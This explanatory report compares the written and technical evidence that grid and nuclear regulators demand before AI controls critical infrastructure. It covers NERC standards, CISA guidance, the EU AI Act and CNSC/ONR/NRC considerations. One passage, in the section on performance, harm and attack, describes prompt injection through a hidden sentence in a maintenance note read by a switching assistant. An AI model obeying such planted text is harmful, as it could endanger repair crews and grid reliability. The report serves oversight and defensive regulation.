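# Written Safeguards and Technical Guarantees for AI That Controls Critical Infrastructure

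## What is being decided when AI is connected to a power plant or grid?

Power plants, electricity grids, waterworks and similar services run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as generators, breakers and valves. Electric utilities already use artificial intelligence around this equipment, mostly to forecast demand and find parts that need repair. Researchers are building systems that would advise control rooms, and an AI could in principle operate the equipment itself. Before a utility connects AI to this equipment, someone has to decide what evidence is good enough. Some of that evidence is written, such as a policy, a procedure or the name of a person who must approve, and the rest is technical, such as test results, mathematical proofs or hardware that cuts the power whatever the AI does. The amount of each kind needed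 depends largely on what the AI's output can affect and how long anyone has to correct it.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. North American generators turn in step and produce alternating current at a frequency of 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz). This frequency shows whether generation matches demand, rising when there is too much generation and falling when a large plant fails. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens each of the four main North American grids to a single large machine.

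When a generator on the grid drops out, frequency starts to fall. For the first few seconds, energy from the spinning mass of the other generators slows the fall. Governors, which work on a generator much as cruise control works on a car, sense the drop and raise output within milliseconds to seconds, with no message from a control room. They stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. If frequency still sinks too far, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

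Bringing frequency back is the job of software called automatic generation control. It runs in the control room of a balancing authority, the organization that matches supply and demand within one area. The software collects measurements every two to six seconds and calculates how many megawatts (MW) the area is out of balance, a figure known as the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

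ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area must help its neighbors when frequency differs from its target. In NERC's worked example, B is −50 and the area has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in and frequency is 60.01 Hz, just above the 60 Hz target. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. To close the gap, the software sends power plants a "raise" signal or a new set point, the target value that a controller tells equipment to hold.

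People mostly work on longer time scales. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Ben Kroposki of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, divides an operator's work into the day-ahead schedule, dispatch during the day, and emergencies. Operators most need help in emergencies, when a control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour.

Protection systems are separate devices that automatically disconnect or shut down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. On a power line, the key device is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage at one point and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a short circuit. According to *Power Systems Protection*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, the relay and breaker can isolate a fault in as little as one to three cycles, or about 17 to 50 milliseconds at 60 Hz. NERC's *Incident Review*,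 published in January 2025, reports similar times in the field. When six faults occurred on one 230-kilovolt line within 82 seconds, the protection system cleared all six properly, taking between 42 and 66 milliseconds each time.

| Layer | What acts | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays and circuit breakers | Tens of milliseconds |
| Inertia | Spinning mass of generators | 0–12 seconds |
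| Primary control | Governors, and motors that draw less power as they slow | 10–60 seconds |
| Secondary control | Automatic generation control, dispatchers | 1–10 minutes |
| Tertiary control | Operators who deploy and restore reserves | 10 minutes to hours |

The layers also affect one another, so the outcome can be bad even when a device works correctly. In July 2026, a mechanical failure in Northern Virginia led the protection system to correctly remove a 230-kilovolt line from service. A test of that line's relay alone would have found nothing wrong. But nearby data centers then unexpectedly disconnected themselves from the grid, and voltage and frequency spiked. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the initial drop in demand at 2,970 MW.

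### Where AI sits now

Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the sensors and actuators. Level 1 is the local controllers, such as the small industrial computers that regulate a single process. Level 2 is the supervisory software and operator screens for one process. Level 3 covers a whole site, and Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks.

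*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, maps AI onto these levels. Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the OT network. The example closest to the machinery is at Level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. The agencies don't count these controllers, so the example shows that they exist but not how common they are.

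Forecasting is the best-documented use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two deployed tools. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts how much electricity large customers with flexible demand will use. Both update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the results of several models, with a separate model for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to analyze market conditions, and the tools do not control any equipment. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to the difficulty of explaining how models reach their results.

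Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data for managing vegetation, and that Consolidated Edison uses it to find equipment problems early. It also reports that on September 17, 2026, the state's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. The regulator presumably did not already have such a list.

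Control-room assistants are at an earlier stage. Kroposki presents a research tool that reads many alarms at once and proposes responses, such as restarting a failed data link or changing generator output, which the operator approves or rejects. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding more work of this kind through its Genesis Mission.

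An executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the new term covers the same technologies, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, and that nobody has to rewrite older regulations or contracts. In practice, agencies use both terms. A page that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, last reviewed in November 2026 uses "SI" in its text and "Artificial Intelligence" in the title of the agency's own project plan. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found the same mixture at other departments.

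That legal definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". New York's regulator uses the same words. The definition includes both a spreadsheet-like forecast and a device that opens a breaker, so classifying a system as AI barely helps determine what evidence it needs. It is more useful to distinguish advisory use, where the AI recommends and a person acts, from closed-loop use, where the AI's output goes directly to the equipment.

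### Four hypothetical uses at one utility

Imagine a utility that is considering four proposals. All four are hypothetical, although the first resembles tools that grid operators already have.

1. **A load-forecasting tool.** It predicts tomorrow's demand hour by hour, and planners use the figures to choose which plants to start. This is advisory use. A bad forecast shows itself over hours, and operators can usually make up the difference from reserves, at a price.
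2. **A switching assistant.** To take a line out of service for repair, an operator has to open breakers and ground the line in a strict order. A language model drafts the steps from the utility's instructions and the present state of the network, and the operator approves each one before it takes effect. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. A wrong step that slips through could put voltage on a line while a crew is working on it.
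3. **A battery controller.** The battery stores 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can charge or discharge at up to 5 MW. A machine-learning controller sends it a new set point every few seconds, and no one approves the individual commands, so this is closed-loop use. In NERC's example above, the battery could close the 5 MW gap by itself. By charging at full power at that moment, it would double the gap.
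4. **A neural-network relay.** A neural network trained on recordings of past faults replaces a conventional protective relay on a transmission line. It has a few tens of milliseconds to act. If it misses a short circuit, the damage continues until a backup relay farther away trips and cuts off a larger area. If it trips for no reason, it takes a healthy line out of service, perhaps on a day when the grid has none to spare.

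Under the first three proposals, the existing protection system stays in place and can contain some of the AI's mistakes. The fourth replaces part of that system with the AI.

### From a procedure to a physical interlock

A written safeguard is a policy, procedure, instruction, contract term or assigned human duty that works only if people or software follow it. A technical guarantee is a stated property of a system that a test, a proof or the physical design shows to hold under stated assumptions and with a stated confidence. Most real protections fall somewhere between the two. For example, suppose the utility wants the hypothetical battery never to discharge below 1 MWh, because deep discharge damages the cells.

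The cheapest way is a procedure in the operating manual that tells the shift operator to watch the charge and stop the battery at 1 MWh. This works if the operator has read the manual, is looking at the right screen and is not busy with something else. A plain-language instruction to the AI also belongs at this end of the range, since it works only if the software follows it.

A logged approval is somewhat stronger. The software holds back any discharge below, for example, 2 MWh until a named person approves it, and it records who did so and when. The utility can then be sure that somebody clicked to approve the discharge, but not that they checked anything first. The record may also be less complete than it appears. An expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what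 it had done or why.

To test a limit, engineers run the controller through thousands of simulated days and count how often the charge falls below 1 MWh. If it never does, they have good evidence about days like the simulated ones. To prove a limit, they show mathematically that no input within a defined range can make the controller send a command that takes the battery below 1 MWh. The proof also covers inputs in that range that nobody thought to simulate. But it is a proof about a model of the battery. If the real charge sensor reads 10% high, the real battery can fall below the limit even though the proof is correct.

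A physical interlock can be a simple circuit that disconnects the battery when cell voltage falls to a fixed value, regardless of any commands. Enforcing that limit then depends on whether the circuit works and is set correctly, not on how the AI behaves.

Further along this range, the utility depends less on someone acting correctly in the moment and more on choices that engineers made beforehand. It always relies partly on written safeguards, though. A person chose the interlock's voltage setting, and the circuit keeps working because people follow a maintenance procedure. Procedures can also cover situations that no designer foresaw, which interlocks can't. An instruction such as "If anything looks wrong, stop and call the supervisor" applies in those situations, provided that someone notices the problem and has time to call.

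### Performance, harm and attack

People who argue about whether an AI is "safe" to connect often mean different things by the word. They may mean that the AI performs well, that it cannot cause harm, or that nobody can turn it against the grid. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for establishing the others.

Performance is the easiest to measure, because the utility can compare the AI's output with what happened. But the usual measure is an average, which hides rare days. Kroposki reports that a typical winter peak in Texas was 57 gigawatts and an extreme one 67, but the actual peak in the February 2021 winter storm reached 69. A forecasting tool could have an excellent record over many ordinary winters without encountering a day like that. Performance can also decline as operating conditions move away from those in the training data. CISA and its partners list this loss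 of accuracy, called drift, among the risks of AI in OT.

Harm depends on the equipment at least as much as on the AI. To assess it, an engineer assumes the AI produces its worst possible output and asks how the plant would respond. A battery controller that loses money on every trade may still be harmless if other equipment keeps the battery within its limits. The neural-network relay could be right 99.9% of the time and still be unacceptable because of what happens in the other 0.1% of cases. CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean only physical safety, and define security separately as the protection of information and information systems.

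Good results on ordinary data are weak evidence of how an AI will handle an input that an attacker designed to make it fail. For example, an attacker might hide a sentence in a maintenance note that the switching assistant's language model reads and treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Attacks can also invalidate a calculation that is sound for accidents. An engineer may treat failures of the AI and its backup as rare, independent events and multiply their probabilities to get a very small number, but an attacker with access to both can make them fail at the same time.

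## What do the rules for electricity grids require?

A utility weighing the four hypothetical proposals would find very few binding rules about AI, although it would find plenty of advice about AI and plenty of binding rules about the grid. North America's mandatory standards require utilities to protect control computers from intruders and put certified people in control rooms, but they treat AI as ordinary software. The European Union has a law about AI, but its requirements for electricity systems start to apply only in December 2027 and may exclude much of the AI that would run a grid from day to day.

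### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed advice is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. The agencies state that complying is voluntary, and none of them checks whether utilities follow it.

The agencies first want an operator to ask whether it needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. If it does need AI, many of the safeguards they recommend are written ones. Senior management should commit to a governance structure. Data owners, model developers and users should each know what they are responsible for, and operating procedures should cover the AI. Contracts should require vendors to disclose any AI in their products, warn the operator if they learn that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch off AI features under agreed conditions.

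The technical side is mostly testing in stages. Engineers start on test equipment, where a rough simulation is good enough and lets them work quickly. They then move to more realistic systems that are still not in production, including "hardware in the loop" setups, which connect real devices to a simulated plant. The AI should go into the live system only after enough of this testing, and should be tested further there.

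The agencies do not define "enough". Their worked example is a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. To succeed, it must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The safety and security requirements are vaguer. Data collection must stay below 80% of network bandwidth, but false alarms need only be "rare". That may be adequate for a tool that advises a maintenance team, but a utility that used the same template for the battery controller would have to decide how rare a wrong set point must be.

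The agencies recommend setting fixed thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails, and making sure staff know in advance how to bypass it. For closed-loop use, they advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", which stops short of a ban. One reason is that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI rewrites control logic while the plant is running, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to determine when a person steps in.

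They are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It is unclear how this applies to the switching assistant. The operator formally makes the decision, but the model drafts the steps that keep a repair crew alive. If the operator approves drafts without working through them, the model is making the safety decision in practice.

The agencies concede that AI systems "may not meet the rigorous safety standards required in critical infrastructure", and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than OT. They also call it an open question whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for OT. They do not ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a defined range. A utility could therefore follow all of the guidance and still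 be unable to show that its AI will never send a harmful command. This gap is understandable because the guidance covers dams, water treatment and traffic control as well as power, but it leaves the operator with the hardest judgment, which is whether the AI is safe enough to use.

### North America's mandatory standards

NERC's reliability standards have legal force. In comments to the US Department of Energy, NERC says it develops and enforces mandatory standards for the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system. This system includes the larger power plants and the high-voltage network, but not local distribution lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards in the United States. Six regional organizations do most of the auditing, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day.

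NERC's other publications aren't binding. Its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is the NERC document closest to this subject, but a utility can't be fined for ignoring it.

**Certified operators.** One binding standard, PER-003, requires the organizations that run the bulk grid to staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination. The standard ensures that a qualified person is on duty and responsible, but it doesn't require that person to approve each command. Automatic generation control and protective relays already act without such approval. How much the operator leaves to software is mostly up to the company.

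**Cybersecurity.** The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the most likely to affect an AI system. NERC's glossary defines which devices they cover. Roughly, a device is covered if its failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the bulk grid needs to operate reliably. The company may not take backup equipment into account when it assesses that harm. It then groups covered devices into systems and ranks each system as high, medium or low impact. High-impact systems, which are found in major control centers, have the most requirements, and low-impact systems have the fewest.

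Applied to the four proposals, the definition gives some odd results:

- The load-forecasting tool probably falls outside, because a bad forecast for tomorrow does no harm within 15 minutes.
- The switching assistant is harder to place. If it can only display text, the company might argue that it is outside. If the approved steps go straight from the assistant to the breakers, it is almost certainly inside.
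- The battery controller is likely to escape because the battery is small. NERC generally registers batteries and solar or wind plants only from about 20 MW upward, and this one is 5 MW.
- The neural-network relay is inside, since it can disconnect a transmission line in a fraction of a second. Depending on the substation, though, it may count only as low impact.

Leaving a single battery outside the rules makes sense, but less so if one company uses the same AI to control a hundred of them, because together they could swing by 500 MW in either direction. NERC has noticed the general problem. In July, Texas RE (2026), the regional organization for Texas, presented a survey ranking security risks, in which attacks on the control systems of companies that aggregate small resources came 17th.

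For a covered system, the company has to produce evidence such as lists of who has access, records of security patches, logs, recovery plans and approvals of changes. Some of this evidence is technical, since an auditor can check that a firewall blocks what it should, but all of it is about security, meaning who can reach the computer and whether anyone has tampered with it. A computer could pass every CIP check while running a battery controller that charges at the wrong moment because of poor training data.

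Other NERC standards deal more directly with whether equipment works correctly, but they were written for conventional devices. PRC-005, the maintenance standard for protection systems, requires owners to verify that a digital relay's settings are as specified. This check is meaningful for a conventional relay because an engineer chose the settings from a calculation that someone else can repeat. A neural network has thousands or millions of learned numbers instead of a few settings. Verifying them would show that nobody had altered the network since it was installed, but not that it recognizes a short circuit.

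### Does any mandatory standard name AI?

As of December 2026, no mandatory NERC standard appears to set requirements specifically for AI that controls the grid. This is consistent with the design of the CIP standards, which FERC describes as results-based, meaning that they do not prescribe a technology or method and leave each company to decide how to comply. There is a good argument for this approach. A 2015 standard that named neural networks would not be useful for language models, and an attacker could open a breaker through any kind of software that can send the command.

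A rule can be neutral about technology only if it requires the right result. The CIP standards require computers to be secure, which doesn't ensure that the software running on them makes safe decisions. This gap mattered less with conventional control software, because engineers could read the program and work out what it would do. They usually can't do that with a learned controller, so someone has to assess separately whether its decisions are safe.

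The next round of revisions seems unlikely to add that question. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reviews whether the existing CIP standards give enough baseline protection against emerging risks. The risk ranking that Texas RE presented lists "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" 18th, but that entry concerns attacks on AI. The roadmap's focus on security does not naturally lead to the problem of an AI that makes a bad decision with no attacker involved. The roadmap also changes no obligations by itself. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, another regional organization, describes the roadmap's proposals as near- and intermediate-term recommendations.

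Two of the roadmap's concerns still matter for AI. One is the low-impact category. When FERC proposed to approve a stricter version of the standard for low-impact systems, it pointed out that most of the grid's cyber systems are in this category and so face fewer requirements. In Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap*, an analyst at Texas RE explains that the grid increasingly depends on these systems, including those at many smaller solar, wind and battery plants. Those plants already run on software, so they are a natural place to try an AI controller.

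The other concern is how slowly the standards change. The American Public Power Association quotes Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, as saying that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards. For example, virtualization, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine, is decades old, but the CIP standards did not properly accommodate it until recently. FERC opened a docket on the subject in 2024 and approved 11 modified standards in March 2026, in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

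NERC is turning next to cloud computing, which matters more for AI because companies usually rent large language models over the internet instead of running them in-house. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards that would suit cloud and third-party systems better. A switching assistant that runs on a vendor's servers would fit more easily into that series than into today's standards, but the new standards would still be about cybersecurity.

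The many data center rules and proposals of 2026 are a separate matter because they treat AI as a customer that uses electricity. They exist because NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centers, and because large data centers can disconnect all at once, as they did in Northern Virginia in July. A rule that keeps a data center connected through a voltage dip may be very important for the grid, but it doesn't determine whether an AI may send commands to a breaker.

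### The EU AI Act: which grid systems count?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the only one of these instruments that both binds companies and sets detailed requirements for AI itself. Its strictest rules for products already in lawful use apply to "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The same entry covers water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

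What the rules require depends almost entirely on the term "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines it as a component that fulfills a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfills a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to the preamble, a system used solely for optimizing performance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

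For critical infrastructure, the original Act's preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description because a building can function without one. The neural-network relay also fits, because a power line needs a relay only when there is a short circuit.

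It is debatable whether the battery controller is a safety component. Its purpose is to balance supply and demand, which is part of running the grid, so on this reading it is not. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, as the controller's might. Oddly, an AI that does the grid's everyday work may face fewer requirements than one that stands by for emergencies, even if a mistake by either could cause a blackout.

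In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidelines that take the narrow view of these questions. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the guidelines treat a system as high-risk under this heading only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is an organization that a government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same relay could therefore be high-risk at a large grid company but not at a small one.

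The European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The high-risk examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of cases on its AI Act help desk, include an AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. The examples that are not high-risk include an AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, and another that warns the control center of a coming outage. The difference may be how critical the decision is, but an outage warning surely concerns grid stability.

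Demand forecasts are outside the high-risk category, so the load-forecasting tool is not high-risk. Forecasts of grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals are also excluded, even though the Commission accepts that a faulty one could affect grid stability. AI cameras that guard a substation's perimeter are high-risk.

AI that does only minor or preparatory work is also exempt from the high-risk category, and the vendor decides for itself whether its system qualifies. This exemption probably would not cover the switching assistant, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a specific recommendation about the case at hand as more than preparation for a human decision. So if the assistant did count as a safety component, the operator's approval of each step would not take it out of the high-risk category.

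These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. National authorities are still likely to start from the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them will need to document its reasons well.

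### What a high-risk system must show

If the neural-network relay is high-risk, most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the AI and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that builds its own relay would be the provider, while one that buys a relay is a *deployer* and has lighter duties. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, monitor it and keep its logs. Three articles of the Act contain most of the substantive requirements.

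**Article 9** requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. The Act does not specify these thresholds. For example, the provider might decide that the relay may miss no more than one short circuit in 10,000, and then test it on enough recorded and simulated faults to check whether it meets that limit.

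**Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and degree of autonomy. These requirements suit the switching assistant. A relay acts in tens of milliseconds, so people can only oversee it by supervising it over weeks and months, or by taking it out of service after something has gone wrong.

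**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It can achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, which allows for the independent barriers that power engineers already use. It must also guard against attacks specific to AI, such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The provider must again work out what "appropriate" means, and the article does not mention mathematical proof.

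The Act therefore requires more technical evidence about AI than any other instrument here. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 43 requires a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to establish that the system meets the requirements. For electricity, the provider carries out this assessment alone. It verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. The 2026 amendment did not change this. Of all the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. Authorities can later demand a provider's documents and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a relay this might happen only after a blackout.

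Self-assessment would be less of a worry if providers had detailed standards to assess themselves against. The Act provides for *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. A good standard could specify how many faults to test a relay on, or what counts as robust. But the standards are late, and the European Union gives their delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. General AI standards also may not settle such questions for power equipment.

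The original date for high-risk systems was August 2, 2026. The amended law moves it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including electricity. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a relay model before that date, it can keep selling the model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. McCann FitzGerald add that systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The exception for existing models might make a manufacturer hesitate to redesign a relay that is losing accuracy as the grid changes, because a significant change would make the full requirements apply.

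### Britain and New York

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, chose guidance over new law. Its *Ethical AI Use in the Energy Sector* (2025) describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, to keep AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance creates no new obligations, but energy companies remain bound by their licenses and by general law on safety and cybersecurity. Ofgem can act if a company breaches its license, whether or not AI was involved. One advantage over the EU's approach is that nobody has to decide whether a battery controller is a "safety component" before the rules apply. The drawback is that companies get little warning of what evidence Ofgem would accept after an accident.

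New York's utility regulator started with the more basic question of where utilities use AI. Its September 2026 order requires them to list every use and, unlike Ofgem's guidance, is binding. The list can provide written evidence that a company has an AI near its circuit breakers, but not of how well that AI was tested. It may still be the right place to begin, since a regulator can hardly ask for tests of systems it doesn't know about. But the regulator defines AI so broadly that the few most important entries could be hard to find unless companies also report what each system can control.

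### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Written evidence | Technical evidence | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance by CISA and partners, 2025 | Voluntary | Assigned roles, procedures, vendor contracts, logs | Staged testing and fallback to non-AI control, with no pass mark | None |
| NERC white paper, 2024 | Voluntary | None required | None required | None |
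| NERC operator certification | Binds organizations that run the bulk grid | Certificates and staffing records | None about the AI | Regional organizations audit |
| CIP standards | Bind registered companies, with fewer duties for low-impact systems | Access lists, change approvals, recovery plans | Working security controls, but nothing on the quality of the AI's decisions | Regional organizations audit |
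| CIP roadmap, 2026 | Recommendations for future standards | None required | None required | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Bind providers and deployers from December 2, 2027 | Risk management records, technical documentation, instructions | Tests against thresholds the provider chooses; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None before sale; authorities can inspect later |
| Ofgem guidance, 2025 | Voluntary, alongside binding licenses | Governance, risk and competence measures | No fixed tests | None for the guidance itself |
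| New York order, 2026 | Binds the state's electric, gas and water companies | A list of AI uses | None in the list itself | The state regulator receives the list |

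## Why do nuclear regulators ask for more?

The main nuclear regulators have hardly any more rules about AI than NERC does. A nuclear plant would still need far more evidence than a grid company before letting an AI control anything important, because the burden of proof is different. NERC's standards list the security controls and certified staff a utility must have, and leave the quality of the software's decisions to the company. A nuclear licensee, the company licensed to run a plant, must show the regulator that it adequately controls the risks of its activities. If it cannot make a convincing case for an AI, it cannot use it, even though no rule mentions AI.

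How much evidence the licensee needs depends on what the equipment does. Engineers list the functions that the plant relies on, such as stopping the chain reaction or removing heat, and rank each by the consequences of its failure. In the international standard IEC 61226, category A functions play a principal role in keeping the plant safe, while category B and C functions play a lesser or more indirect one. Engineers then class each system by its most important function, and the class determines how rigorously the licensee must design, test and document it. Software for category A functions has its own standard, IEC 60880. The United States uses a simpler scheme that mostly separates "safety-related" equipment from the rest.

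The category depends on the function, whatever technology performs it. A neural network that shut down a reactor would have to meet the same requirements as the circuits it replaced. NERC's impact ratings also rank systems by consequence, but only to set security requirements, while the nuclear categories determine how much evidence the company needs that the computer will perform its function.

### The three regulators' four regions

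*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the fullest account of how this applies to AI. It sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts.

| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with a person supervising or not involved |
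|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three | Region four |

The most important distinction is between regions three and four, and it depends on whether anyone can verify the AI's output before it takes effect. The regulators' examples for region three are tools that help design or maintain safety systems. An engineer has time to check such a tool's work, though the check has to be thorough because a hidden error could do serious harm. The examples for region four are AI-optimized control and protection algorithms. In that region, the AI itself has to work properly, or something more robust has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

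A system is not in region three just because a person approves each output. The regulators accept that people might in principle be able to check a region four system's output, but not within a reasonable time. If the hypothetical utility's four proposals were for a nuclear plant, the neural-network relay would clearly belong in region four. The switching assistant would belong in region three if the operator had the time and information to work through every step. On a night with 1,000 alarms an hour, it might in practice be in region four.

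The two lower-risk regions also need some care. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI analyzes maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbines then have more needless trips, some of which shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. The AI wasn't connected to any safety system, so a review that looked only at its connections would have missed the problem.

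The regulators already accept machines that act alone, such as reactor protection systems. CNSC, ONR and NRC call this *automation*, because the system follows rules written in advance. They use *autonomy* for a system that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when the circuit malfunctions, but they usually can't do this with a neural network.

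### Why the simplest technology wins

Nuclear engineering standards favor the simplest possible technology, so that engineers can analyze how it fails and few kinds of failure remain unknown. CNSC, ONR and NRC apply this preference to AI. In their view, AI may be the wrong choice where it complicates a straightforward system, and where a licensee does use AI, it may be best to pair it with the simplest technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm. For example, a conventional system could limit the range of commands the AI can send. If every command in that range is safe, the licensee has much less to prove about the AI.

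The regulators say some uses of AI "would be very challenging to justify" because a failure could do so much harm and, in some cases, conventional technology could not step in effectively. They say new design and analysis techniques might make it possible to verify AI for such uses, but someone would have to demonstrate those techniques clearly first. The regulators do not ban these uses, but a licensee can't get approval for a high-consequence AI just by promising to supervise it closely.

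Nuclear regulators ask for more mainly because, as of 2024, they knew of no method to quantify the probability that an AI component would fail. Reactor safety analysis depends heavily on such probabilities. An engineer who knows roughly how often a valve sticks can work out whether two valves are enough, but can't do the same for a neural network without knowing its failure rate. The regulators also thought most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. If a system keeps learning after installation, even good test results can soon be out of date.

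The regulators make allowances where AI reduces another danger. If it lets workers stay away from a hazardous glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, the benefit may far outweigh a small risk of damage to the cabinet. The regulators also suggest how a licensee might proceed when no standard covers its AI, such as a tool that advises control-room operators. The licensee would start from existing standards for control rooms, software and classification, identify where the AI does not fit them, and add protections for the remaining risks.

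According to its disclaimer, the document is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three regulators, so licensees can't cite it as proof of compliance and inspectors can't cite it as grounds for a violation. Approval by one regulator would not oblige the others to approve a similar use. The document is probably still a good indication of what a licensee would be asked, because most of the questions follow from the duty to demonstrate safety.

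### Do the US rules leave room for AI?

In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting assessment, by the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024. According to the NRC, it covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. It found the framework "generally sufficient", though clarification or more guidance might help in some areas.

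According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers looked at the guides first because these are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, they asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. They found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted these gaps into eight categories, four of which matter most for AI that controls equipment.

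Some guides assume, often implicitly, that an operator or technician will do a task. For example, if a guide describes how an operator should respond to a leak, it is unclear whether an AI that closes the valve by itself complies. Most of the regulations require only that someone or something complete the action, so the conflict is mainly in the guides.

Guides on testing before start-up list the systems to test, but they may not include AI. The researchers expected any AI in a safety system to need full testing, including tests of software malfunctions and of whether the system fails safely. They also wanted thorough cybersecurity tests for all AI, whether or not it is in a safety system.

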